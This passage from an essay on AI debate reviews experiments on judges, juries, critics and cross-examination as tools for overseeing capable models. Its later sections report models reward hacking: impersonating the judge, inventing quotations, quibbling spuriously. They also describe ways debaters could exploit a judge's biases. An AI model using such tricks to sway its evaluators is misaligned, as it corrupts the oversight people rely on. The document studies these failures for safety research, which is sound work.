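The rise from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), but the low starting point is partly a result of the design. Carro and colleagues wanted about half of the judges to hold the false general belief, and they randomly removed some responses where the groups were uneven. That belief makes the wrong statement look more plausible, so the judges began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They therefore had more room to improve than the consultancy group, which began at 51.3 per cent. If they had guessed at random the second time, they would still have risen to about 50 per cent.

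Debate moved judges mainly towards the right answer, whereas consultancy moved them at about the same rate in both directions. Of the 54 judges who were wrong before the debate, 19 (35 per cent) switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right (11 per cent) switched to the wrong one. In consultancy, 41 per cent of initially wrong judges and 44 per cent of initially right ones switched (own arithmetic from the published percentages). The final accuracy is weaker evidence for debate, because 53 of the 92 judges ended up right, and tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in eleven.

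In Rahman and colleagues' study, mainstream judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. About half of this difference arose because consultancy made the judges less accurate. When a mainstream judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge ended with the right answer in only 39.5 per cent of sessions. For sceptics, the advantage of debate was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

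Prior beliefs had very different effects in the two studies. The sceptics began almost as accurate as the people with mainstream views, probably because most of the individual claims can't be judged from a general outlook on the pandemic. Someone who rightly believes that masks protect people may still misjudge a claim that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the general belief bore directly on the statement under debate. The accuracy of judges with the false belief rose from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent, but it remained below 50 per cent in every version of the experiment, and none of the improvements was statistically significant on its own.

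An evaluator of the successor theory could easily hold a mistaken general belief of this kind, for example about what justifies trust. The human results suggest that a debate might reduce the mistake's effect but not remove it, and that the evaluator would become more confident. Average confidence rose from 58.2 to 67.9 on a 100-point scale after debate, and from 57.4 to 73.4 after consultancy, where accuracy fell slightly.

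Judges' confidence was somewhat informative about whether they were right. Among people who had read a debate, those who gave a confidence of at least 85 were right 75.0 per cent of the time, compared with 61.3 per cent for everyone. Rahman and colleagues scored confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

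Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate about one statement corrects beliefs about related ones. They asked 89 people about one statement, showed them a debate on it, and then asked about a different statement on the same subject. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent on the first statement before the debate and 58.4 per cent on the new one after it. The paper treats this as evidence of transfer, mainly because 58.4 per cent is close to the 57.6 per cent accuracy of judges who were asked about the statement they had seen debated. But 58.4 per cent is not significantly better than chance (the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 49 to 67), so the data are compatible with substantial transfer and with none. If a debate corrected an evaluator's belief about one premise of a theory, she couldn't assume that she understood the rest of it better.

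### Juries

Irving and colleagues suggested majority voting as one remedy for unreliable judges. Carro and colleagues tested this by reanalysing their data. They put 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. With votes weighted by confidence, the groups were right 45.8 per cent of the time before the debate and 65.3 per cent after it. With equal votes, the figures were 43.1 and 62.5 per cent. Both increases were statistically significant.

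The groups "voted" before and after the debate, so these increases measure its effect on their votes. Voting itself seems to have added little, since individual judges in another part of the study reached 63.0 per cent after reading a debate, without any vote.

A simple formula shows why a small jury can't do much here. If three judges make independent decisions and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

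3p² − 2p³.

If three independent judges are each right with probability 0.6, their majority vote is right with probability about 0.65. If each is right with probability 0.44, the figure falls to 0.41, so voting makes judges who are usually wrong slightly worse. The study's juries followed this pattern in part. With weighted votes, groups in which most members began with the true general belief reached 86.1 per cent accuracy after the debate, while groups in which most began with the false one reached 44.4 per cent. On a conceptual question, nobody could tell which of these groups a jury resembled.

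Discussion among judges didn't improve their accuracy. When small groups of people talked for three to ten minutes after a debate, their accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1. People who discussed a debate with two language models improved slightly, but not significantly.

Panels made up only of language models were also disappointing. Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than three, and requiring three copies to reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Discussion helped only when the panel combined different models with different assigned personas, as expected if copies of one model share errors. In seven-member panels of this kind, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Carro and colleagues varied the models and the personas together, so the improvement cannot be attributed to either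 one alone.

### When a model judge gains from a critic

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like weaker models to judge debates instead. Carro and colleagues found that reading debates did not consistently help these judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop just short of statistical significance, and three other commercial models barely changed. The smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.

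Most of these models had already learned the facts, so the experiment poorly simulated a judge who does not know the answer. Carro and colleagues tried to correct for this by instructing models to hold a true or false general belief. Debate then raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy slightly, from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent, when its assigned belief was true, and lowered it from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent when the belief was false. However, the instructions also told the models to give up the belief if the debate provided strong enough reasons. A model that kept its belief may have been following the instruction to hold it rather than judging badly.

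The small open models were also sensitive to the order of the arguments. With no assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3 per cent of the time when the correct argument came first and 42.4 per cent when it came second. Experimenters can average over both orders, but an evaluator with one verdict on one debate has to run the debate again with the order reversed to find out whether the order decided the verdict.

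Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed results. They gave the judge the whole problem and a proposed answer, so debaters had no hidden evidence to reveal. A "proposer" solved the problem, and a "critic" then decided whether to agree. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems, scored by hidden tests, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid.

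Judges were scored by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by approving everything. For each of the two verdicts ("correct" and "incorrect"), let h count the times the judge gave it rightly, f the times the judge gave it wrongly, and m the times the judge should have given it but didn't. The verdict's score is 2h / (2h + f + m), and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.

The table shows how many percentage points debate added to macro-F1. The last two columns give the approximate share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, which I calculated from the published error rates and the proposers' success rates.

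| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Gain from debate | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy | Wrong answers accepted, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 61% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 49% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 70% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 42% | 42% |
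| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 38% | 43% |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helped when two conditions held. The critic had to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when shown only the answer. The judge also had to check the critic's claims instead of merely reporting them.

One of the programming problems illustrates both conditions. The program had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total for the sizes of its subtrees, or say that this was impossible. The critic pointed out that the total for n nodes is at least 2n − 1, but the program accepted any total from n upwards. For three nodes, the minimum is 5, but the program would have accepted 3. The judge had approved this program when it saw no critic. After reading the critic's argument, it confirmed the limit, worked through an example that neither debater had given,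 and rejected the program.

In a problem from one of the unsuccessful pairings, the critic correctly objected that the program failed when its input was 0. The judge replied that the program had a special rule for that input, which it did not, and approved it with 99 per cent confidence. In the two pairings without a gain, the judges checked less once a critic was present. The smaller gpt-oss model had done some checking of its own in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. (A language model classified these transcripts and nobody verified its classifications, so the size of the fall is more reliable than the exact percentages.)

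The study has only five pairings, and both conditions fail together in two of them, so it can't show whether either condition would be enough without the other. A further test supports the view that the critic's advantage matters. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge in the first pairing with the model used as the critic, the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points. Even without a critic, the stronger judge did better than the weaker one, so it had less to gain from debate. A simpler prompt for the weaker judge also cut the gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points, so part of the original gain depended on how the judge was instructed.

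In the pairings where debate helped, the critic's opening statement accounted for almost all of the benefit. Judges who saw only that statement gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time. The theorems about debate rely on narrowing a dispute over many rounds, but these tasks were small enough for a judge to check an objection at once, so the result doesn't test the theorems. It still gives evaluators a practical reason to ask for one independent critique before running a long debate.

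### Judges mostly err by accepting

Elasky and colleagues also counted false acceptances and false rejections separately. They tested five pairings in four formats, and in 14 of the 20 combinations false acceptances made up at least 70 per cent of the judge's errors. This is more striking because most proposed answers were right, so judges had fewer chances to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. The six exceptions were the weakest pairing in all four formats, and the Gemini and Claude judges when they saw an answer with no argument for it.

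Those last two exceptions suggest that advocacy causes false acceptances. When the Claude judge saw only the proposer's answer, it wrongly rejected correct answers in 21.0 per cent of all cases and wrongly accepted incorrect ones in 16.0 per cent. When the proposer also defended its answer, wrong rejections fell to 2.5 per cent and wrong acceptances rose to 27.7 per cent. An evaluator reading an AI's theory is in the same position as a judge who hears the proposer's defence, because the theory always comes with an argument for it.

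Adding a critic reduced this problem, but in all five pairings the critics had a similar bias, missing real flaws more often than they invented false ones. By my calculation, the Claude critic agreed with about half of the wrong answers it saw. In the successful pairings, judges were about as accurate as the critic, so a judge who relies on a critic will tend to miss the same flaws.

### Which conceptual questions resemble these tasks

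In each of the recent experiments, the debater with the right answer could point to something outside the argument, such as Concorde, a journal article or an input that broke a program. (Nobody had trained these debaters to exploit their judges, and such training could make the results worse.) Debaters can expose many faults in conceptual arguments in a similar way. An author may misreport what a philosopher wrote, ignore a published reply, or draw a conclusion that does not follow. A model that has read the literature may know about the fault when the judge does not, and it can show the judge a passage or a derivation. Suppose the successor theory's theorem defines trust as a predicted success rate, but its conclusion treats trust as a justified attitude. A critic can show the problem by quoting the two sentences side by side.

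Debate therefore has its best chance with questions such as these:

- whether a set of voting axioms is inconsistent;
- what a decision theory recommends in a fully described case;
- whether an objection already has a reply in the literature.

Someone who knows the answer can show it to someone who doesn't. The premise about Aunt Dahlia also belongs here, because a critic can spell out what it implies.

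There is much less reason to expect debate to help when the debaters and the judge have the same facts and considerations but disagree about how much each consideration counts. Examples include whether a voting axiom is fair and whether the successor theory's formal condition amounts to justified trust. A very capable model might still weigh the considerations better than a person would, but it could not demonstrate this to the judge. In the two pairings where the critic was no better than the judge, debate had no measurable benefit. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate can turn a vague judgement into smaller objections that are easier to assess, but they describe this as an untested hypothesis.

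Overlooked considerations are a mixed case. Once a debater raises the problem of infinite utility, a judge who had never thought of it can see that it is relevant to utilitarianism. But she must still decide how much it counts against the theory, and the debater may know no more about that than she does.

Ambiguity makes the comparison harder, as Elasky and colleagues found by accident. In earlier tests on a popular set of programming problems, judges accepted 90 per cent of the failing programs after debate, compared with 30 per cent when they saw only the proposed answer. The researchers traced much of this to faults in the problems. One problem required a value for each day in a range of dates, including both end dates. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten values, and both debaters produced ten, but the official test required nine. An automated review flagged faults in 57 per cent of the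 problems, most often because the instructions had more than one reasonable reading. Programmers can rewrite an ambiguous instruction, but conceptual disputes are often about the meaning of a term like "trust", so a judge who accepts a "wrong" answer may have accepted a right answer to a slightly different question.

Hidden-answer experiments also score the conclusion, not the argument. Elasky and colleagues decided against including mathematics after pilot debates showed that a correct answer can rest on an unjustified step. In one, the proposer reached the correct final number by assuming that a certain sequence was the best possible, and the critic approved this crucial step without checking it. A scorer who looked only at the answer would count that as a success. Evaluating conceptual arguments requires knowing how often judges notice bad steps, which their accuracy about final answers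 measures only indirectly.

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring two things before relying on debate: whether the critic outperforms the judge on the kind of question at hand, and whether the judge checks what the critic says. An evaluator can't measure the first on questions without known answers. She could measure it on related questions that do have them, such as whether a critic can find planted errors in decision-theoretic derivations, but she would be assuming that the skill carries over. The second doesn't require known answers, because she can read the judge's reasoning and see whether the judge worked through the critic's objection or only repeated it.

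## Experiments in which arguments exploit the judge's weaknesses

In the recent debate experiments, nobody had trained the debaters to win or told them to exploit a judge's habits. But a developer who trains models through debate would reward them for winning. A debater can win by being right, but it can also win by learning what sways the judge, which researchers call "judge hacking". Soon after debate was proposed, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) considered a debater that finds a "bug" in the human judge.

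Some researchers have since written manipulative arguments on purpose and measured how people respond. Others have trained models against a fixed judge and watched what the models learned.

### Who stole the necklace?

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate four short detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent person whom readers had suspected most. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a cocktail party. The thief is a guest whose pointed heels leave marks in the thick carpet, and the innocent suspect is a colonel whose baggy suit has large pockets.

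Each side spoke three times, first recounting facts, then arguing, then rebutting. The debaters could interpret the evidence in the story but could not invent any. The human judges read only the debate.

Liu and colleagues then used one of four manipulations to rewrite the arguments and rebuttals of either the side accusing the culprit or the other side. They made two versions of each combination of manipulation and side. With one unmanipulated debate per story, this gave 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. The 369 participants, recruited online, judged one debate each and earned a small bonus if they identified the culprit.

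The table shows how far each manipulation shifted verdicts towards the side that used it, in percentage points.

| Manipulation | What the debater did | Shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Added a second relevant reason, with facts to support it | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one opening fact as the standard for judging the rest | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
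| Fallacies | Relied on a fallacy such as a straw man or a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| All four pooled | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The shift is statistically significant when the manipulations are pooled (p = 0.002), but not for any single manipulation. Only about 75 people judged each one, and there is no evidence in the data that one works better than another.

The figure of 8.6 comes from comparing the two places where a manipulation could go. Call the side that spoke first A and the other side B. Liu and colleagues modelled the log-odds that a judge chooses A as α + βX, where X is 1 if A used the manipulation, −1 if B did and 0 if neither did. With σ converting log-odds into a probability, the shift is

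½[σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)].

In the raw data, 66.9 per cent of judges chose A when A's arguments were manipulative, and 49.7 per cent chose A when B's were. Half of that difference is 8.6 percentage points.

The unmanipulated debates fit this model poorly, because 70.8 per cent of their judges chose A. Manipulating A's arguments therefore brought A no visible benefit, so the whole observed effect came from manipulating B's. This may be chance, since only 72 people judged the unmanipulated debates. But it means the evidence for a shift is better than the evidence about how much a debater gains by manipulating instead of arguing plainly.

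The length manipulation produced the largest shift in the table, but this shift is the least convincing example of bias because the manipulation also added evidence. A judge who moves towards a side that gives two relevant reasons instead of one isn't obviously making a mistake.

A more important limitation is that Liu and colleagues kept the opponent's speeches unchanged, so if the manipulative debater misrepresented the opponent's position, nobody pointed it out. Debate is supposed to work because opponents can correct such misrepresentations, and a live opponent might have reduced the manipulation's effect.

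### Debates that had already fooled a model

Liu and colleagues screened the debates before any person saw them. A language model first scored the quality of both sides, and each side needed at least 27 points out of 30. Six other language models then judged every debate. A manipulated debate passed only if, compared with the plain version, at least one of the six changed its verdict towards the manipulative side and none changed in the other direction. If a debate failed, the researchers generated a new one.

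This rule guaranteed a large effect on the models. They identified the culprit in 54 per cent of their verdicts on plain debates, in 78 per cent when the manipulation favoured the truth and in 28 per cent when it opposed the truth (own arithmetic from the published verdicts). The shift for the models was about 25 points, compared with 8.6 points for people on the same measure. In the most extreme case, five of the six models were right about a stolen school trophy in the plain debate, but all six were wrong when the wrong side used legal jargon. We can't tell from these figures whether models or people are easier to fool, because the models' own verdicts determined which debates were kept.

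The estimate of 8.6 points therefore applies to manipulations that had already worked on at least one model. A debater who used untested jargon would probably gain less. The screening may also have favoured drafts that were better arguments, since clearer reasoning can also change a model's verdict.

The selection is still a realistic stand-in for a trained debater, though probably too mild. Training also favors whatever wins, but over many more attempts and against the actual judge instead of six substitutes.

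### What the judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed biased debating. In manipulated debates 55.2 per cent said they had, compared with 48.6 per cent in plain debates. Only 29.6 per cent could identify the manipulative side, and only 11.1 per cent could identify the type of manipulation.

People who identified the manipulative side had chosen it 47.7 per cent of the time, compared with 63.2 per cent for those who did not identify it. Recognising the manipulation may have helped them resist it. But they were asked about bias after giving their verdict, so people who had already decided against a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

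They were also no better at finding the culprit, getting 52.3 per cent right compared with 51.2 per cent. In half of the manipulated debates, the manipulative side accused the right person, so spotting the manipulation did not reveal who was guilty. Similarly, an evaluator who catches a fallacy in the successor theory learns that its argument is unsound, but its condition on designs might still be correct.

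Nothing else the participants reported about themselves protected them. Those who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Familiarity with the particular manipulation made no difference, and people who knew detective stories well did worse than people who didn't.

Judges were right about 51 per cent of the time whether or not the debate contained a manipulation (own arithmetic), because the manipulations led them towards the correct answer as often as away from it. The puzzles were also so hard that judges performed at chance even in debates without manipulation, and rhetoric may matter less when judges understand the question better.

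Liu and colleagues also report a large effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 per cent when that side spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story. The culprit's accuser always went first in the stories about the necklace and a missing quarterback, which seem to have been the two easiest, and always second in the other two. With only four stories, nobody can separate the effect of order from the difficulty of the stories. (The main result avoids this problem, because each manipulation appeared on both sides of every story.)

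The necklace story suggests that relying on physical evidence might help judges. Of the 50 who explained their verdicts, 34 relied on physical evidence, such as the heel marks, and 29 of them were right. Only 4 of the other 16 were right, and many of those 16 had focused on the colonel's pockets. Liu and colleagues propose directing judges towards evidence that bears directly on the answer, but they haven't tested whether that would improve accuracy, and conceptual arguments rarely contain such evidence.

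### What models learn when they must please a judge

Liu and colleagues told their models which tricks to use, but models can also learn tricks during training without being instructed to, as happened when Wen and colleagues trained models on simulated human approval.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic can prevent reward hacking, in which a model obtains a high reward without doing the task properly. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model's reward depends on another model's verdict. The researchers trained a model on hard mathematics problems and left the answers out of its reward so that they could use them to check the effects of training.

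1. Alice, the model in training, solves a problem. Her private reasoning stays hidden and the judge sees only her written solution.
2. In the debate version, Bob writes a critique. Bob is the same model in another role.
3. A weaker model that never changes votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six votes favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and he receives 0.25.

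Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising, but eventually her accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less related to the truth. She had learned to write passages posing as the judge or the critic. These appeared in about 90 per cent of her solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60 per cent. She also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes claimed that the problem was flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

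With Bob, these behaviours mostly did not develop, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's best accuracy on new problems was 72.6 per cent without a critic, 74.7 with Bob, and 77.3 when the reward came from the real answers, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. Kenton and colleagues care more about accuracy after the peak, because a developer who has no answers can't tell when to stop training. Accuracy stayed near its best level with debate but declined without it.

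The critic could exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs, Bob's critiques grew longer and longer until he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. The limit also prevents a critic from explaining a subtle error at length, which would be a serious drawback for an argument like the successor theory.

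Even with the limit, Bob did not become a neutral reviewer. In one version he was told to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws, but he was rewarded only for Alice's losses. Late in training, he rarely conceded anything. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as by asking whether the numbers had to be real or could be complex. These quibbles seldom won a majority of the judge's votes because mathematical wording usually has an obvious reading, but a quibble about what "trust" means would be much harder to dismiss.

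The judge became less accurate when the researchers turned off its private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply restored much of the lost accuracy, though she too began writing in capital letters and making accusations.

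Kenton and colleagues also instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and Alice's accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. They suspect that solving the problems was an easier way to win than misleading the judge. This is encouraging for mathematics, but it depends on there being a correct solution that the judge tends to recognise. Arguing for the right answer may not be the easier way to win on a conceptual question.

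Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with worse results, training debaters on mathematics with a weaker model as judge. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues think the results differed partly because Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of the easier problems, which led them to restrict the model's private reasoning. In both experiments, the solver improved while its critic learned bad behavior, so better answers do not imply honest criticism.

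### Knowing the truth and persuading the judge of it

Bob stopped improving fairly early in the main experiment, so Kenton and colleagues tested whether he could do better. They kept Alice's solutions fixed and trained Bob with the correct answers. He learned to say accurately whether a solution was right, but made only slow progress when his task was to bring the judge to the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes too noisy for him to learn from.

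Bob therefore struggled more to persuade the judge than to know the answer. He could learn to recognise right answers, but he couldn't make the judge check his claims, and Elasky and colleagues found that this checking was just as necessary.

Some of the same researchers had seen this problem two years earlier. For *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, they read 24 debates in which their best judge had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve concerned simple logical deductions, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often pointed out its opponent's mistake, but the judge didn't use this information. The other 12 debates concerned common misconceptions. In six of those, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing an interpretation that supported its answer.

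Kenton and colleagues warn that when nobody can verify the answer, a model judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from plausible or flattering ones. They say the most critical open problem is whether debate's benefits transfer to such questions. Their experiments, like the earlier hidden-answer ones, scored only final answers.

### How a few errors can be enough

The theorems about debate leave aside the judge's systematic errors, but these errors also matter in training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer could argue that a system trained by debate is safe, names them as the only judging errors to worry about.

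According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue on theoretical grounds in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026) that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win, and that diverse juries may reduce the risk.

As a debate narrows, a debater usually chooses how to break up its own argument, so a dishonest one can try to put the falsehood in a small claim that the judge will wrongly accept. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 1 per cent of false small claims, and the debater can place the falsehood in 100 ways. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one placement works is 63 per cent. With 300 ways, the chance is 95 per cent (own arithmetic). The debater doesn't have to know in advance which placement will work, because training rewards it for finding one that works.

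Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a rule to guard against this. Suppose people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob, who is attacking Alice's claim, may then overrule the judge's answers to a set of questions making up no more than ε of the total. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives any errors of that size.

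The rule needs a definition of "the total", which Irving admits is a problem. People might err on 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet but on most of the strange ones that trained debaters steer them towards. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could determine ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answers. The suggestions in reply were to compare ordinary judgements with those of larger and more expert teams, or to raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it a little. The first method would miss any error that the experts share, and the second would set ε according to usefulness rather than safety.

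Another objection in the same discussion was that the answers relevant to any one question may be a tiny fraction of all answers. Bob could then overrule all of them, and Alice would lose even if she were right, so the rule would replace false acceptances with false rejections.

A jury reduces the number of claims that fool the court, which leaves a dishonest debater fewer weak points to exploit. If each judge misjudges 10 per cent of small claims and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three judges gets 2.8 per cent of them wrong, and a majority vote of nine gets about 0.09 per cent wrong (own arithmetic).

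When a bias pushes every judge in the same direction, voting can strengthen it. In Liu and colleagues' manipulated debates, 58.6 per cent of judges chose the manipulative side. If three judges each had that chance of choosing it and voted independently, the majority would choose that side about 63 per cent of the time. The participants lived in 35 countries, so even an internationally diverse jury could share a weakness for long arguments and technical language.

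Juries have shown only a small measured benefit so far, but one result from Carro and colleagues supports making them diverse. When copies of one model discussed a question, those who began in the minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than those who began in the minority with a wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in diverse panels.

For conceptual questions, the most useful jury would contain people who make mistakes for different reasons, such as philosophers from rival schools. But choosing them requires some idea of what mistakes they make. Training in the same field may also give them a common blind spot, which a debater rewarded for winning would tend to find.

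### When nobody has the answers

Evaluators can detect some manipulation without knowing who is right. Liu and colleagues estimate the shift from which side the judges chose and which side used the manipulation, so they don't need to know who the culprit is. An evaluator could test the successor theory the same way, by giving one group of readers the original text and another group the same reasoning in more technical language. If the second group accepted the theory more often, the evaluator would know that the readers were responding to style. Reading the transcripts would also reveal crude tricks, such as Alice's impersonation of the judge.

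These methods detect only tricks that someone has thought to look for. Selective evidence, or a definition that changes slightly between sections, looks much like ordinary argument, and there may be no neutral version to compare it with.

A second judge may not help either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models for tasks without checkable answers, then scored them with a separate model that served as the gold standard. Models trained against judges that reason before giving a verdict scored highly by learning to write adversarial outputs, texts that exploit a judge's weaknesses. These outputs also scored highly on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark with a model as judge.

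When Alice was trained without a critic, her approval scores rose throughout while her accuracy fell. Kenton and colleagues could see this because they had the correct answers to the problems. If Alice had been writing theories about justified trust, they would have had only the rising approval scores.

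## Cross-examination by independent models

A model trained to win approval can polish its argument, but it can't prepare for every question about it. Cross-examination can therefore expose conflicting answers, and noticing a conflict doesn't require knowing the truth.

"Independent" has two meanings here. Copies of the model that wrote the argument are independent if none of them knows what the others said, which an evaluator can ensure by starting separate conversations. Different models are independent if they make different mistakes, and this is much harder to arrange.

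### A word that changes its meaning

In *Writeup*, their 2020 account of debate experiments at OpenAI, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe an argument about an iceberg floating in a tub with an air bubble inside it. One debater claimed that when the air escapes, the iceberg displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If the opponent questioned the extra displacement, the debater could say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice, which does displace more water. If the opponent questioned the overflow, the debater could say that it meant the ice and air together, even though their total displacement doesn't change. The honest side often failed to explain this switch in the 250 characters available. The judge couldn't simply penalize ambiguity, because honest debaters were also ambiguous.

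Barnes and colleagues let a debater question a copy of its opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The debater picks one of the opponent's statements and asks about it in at most 200 characters. The copy, taken just after the opponent wrote that statement, replies without knowing how the debate continued. The debater can repeat the question about ten times and show the judge whichever reply it prefers.

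The successor theory could contain a similar switch. Suppose it makes two claims:

- A builder can trust any successor whose design meets the condition.
- If a builder can trust a successor, it may accept conclusions that it cannot check.

Suppose also that the theory's theorem shows only that such a successor will keep performing as well as it did in tests. If "trust" means expecting that performance, the claim about designs is true, but the claim about unchecked conclusions is unsupported because the tests covered only conclusions that someone could check. If "trust" means being justified in relying on the successor beyond what anyone can check, the claim about unchecked conclusions is true almost by definition, but the theorem no longer supports the claim about designs.

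Suppose a successor has passed every test, but its builder has no idea why it works. A critic could ask ten copies of the author, saved just after it wrote the theory, whether the builder can trust the successor in the theory's sense. If the copies answer yes, the critic attacks the claim about unchecked conclusions. If they answer no, the critic attacks the claim about designs. If they disagree, the critic shows the judge both answers. The copies can't choose a definition of trust to protect the claim under attack, as the author could in an open debate, because they aren't told which claim that is.

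Ten copies are usually enough to expose an author with no settled meaning in mind. If each copy says yes with probability 0.7, the chance that all ten give the same answer is below 3 per cent (own arithmetic). However, if a sound author gives a careless answer 5 per cent of the time, ten copies will produce at least one careless answer 40 per cent of the time, and the critic may show the judge only that one. An evaluator should ask to see all ten. A commenter on the proposal also worried that a critic could ask a question so abstruse that even honest copies would answer it differently. Questions about the exact limits of "trust" could easily have this effect.

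There is little evidence that the method works. Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help but gave no success rates. They tested it with human debaters, who can't be copied, so they approximated the copies by replaying a round when an answer seemed to have changed. With a language model, the experimenter only has to delete the later part of the conversation and ask again.

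In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long and take exponential time to check. A judge could never read such a solution, but the critic can ask a copy of the author about any detail. A dishonest author therefore has to settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself. Cross-examination does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because the critic still has to know which details to ask about.

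Barnes and colleagues also worried that an author might avoid saying anything specific enough to contradict. They hoped a critic could then quote the evasive answer whenever the author tried to rely on the point it had evaded. They also suspected that the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, because a debater has to be unpredictable to its opponent but predictable to its own copies, and the opponent is itself a copy. Without an equilibrium, training could be unstable.

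### One model questions another

In the other form of cross-examination, an examiner questions the author directly and looks for contradictions. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early test, used this method to find factual errors. The author, a language model, made a claim such as "The Greek god of marriage is Hera". An examiner model asked it several questions about the claim, read the answers, asked follow-up questions for up to five turns, then decided whether the claim was correct. In this example, the author replied that the god of marriage was Hymenaeus, and the examiner rejected the claim.

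The claims came from four sets of factual questions, with 1,000 questions from each. When GPT-3 both made and examined the claims, and a majority of three examinations decided the verdict, it caught 71 to 78 per cent of the false claims, depending on the set. It also rejected about 5 to 20 per cent of the true ones (own calculation from the published rates). Asking the model whether it was sure exposed only 18 to 23 per cent of the false claims. In another version, ChatGPT examined claims made by a small Llama model and caught 74 to 77 per cent of the false ones. This doesn't show whether a separate model is a better examiner than a copy, because the model making the claims also changed.

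Cohen and colleagues also asked the models to write false claims deliberately. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-3 caught 98.5 per cent of its deliberate falsehoods but only 72.1 per cent of its mistakes. The difference was smaller on two other sets and absent on the fourth. This is probably because a model that can produce the correct answer will give it when the question is put differently, which a mistaken model cannot do.

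In one example from the study, a model claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six. When the examiner asked how many there were, the model repeated that there were eight and added that three edges meet at each, both of which are true of a cube. In about 80 per cent of the sampled cases where an examiner accepted a false claim, the model that made the claim had answered at least one question wrongly. Cohen and colleagues suspect that the model's false beliefs were consistent with each other, so the examiner had no contradiction to find.

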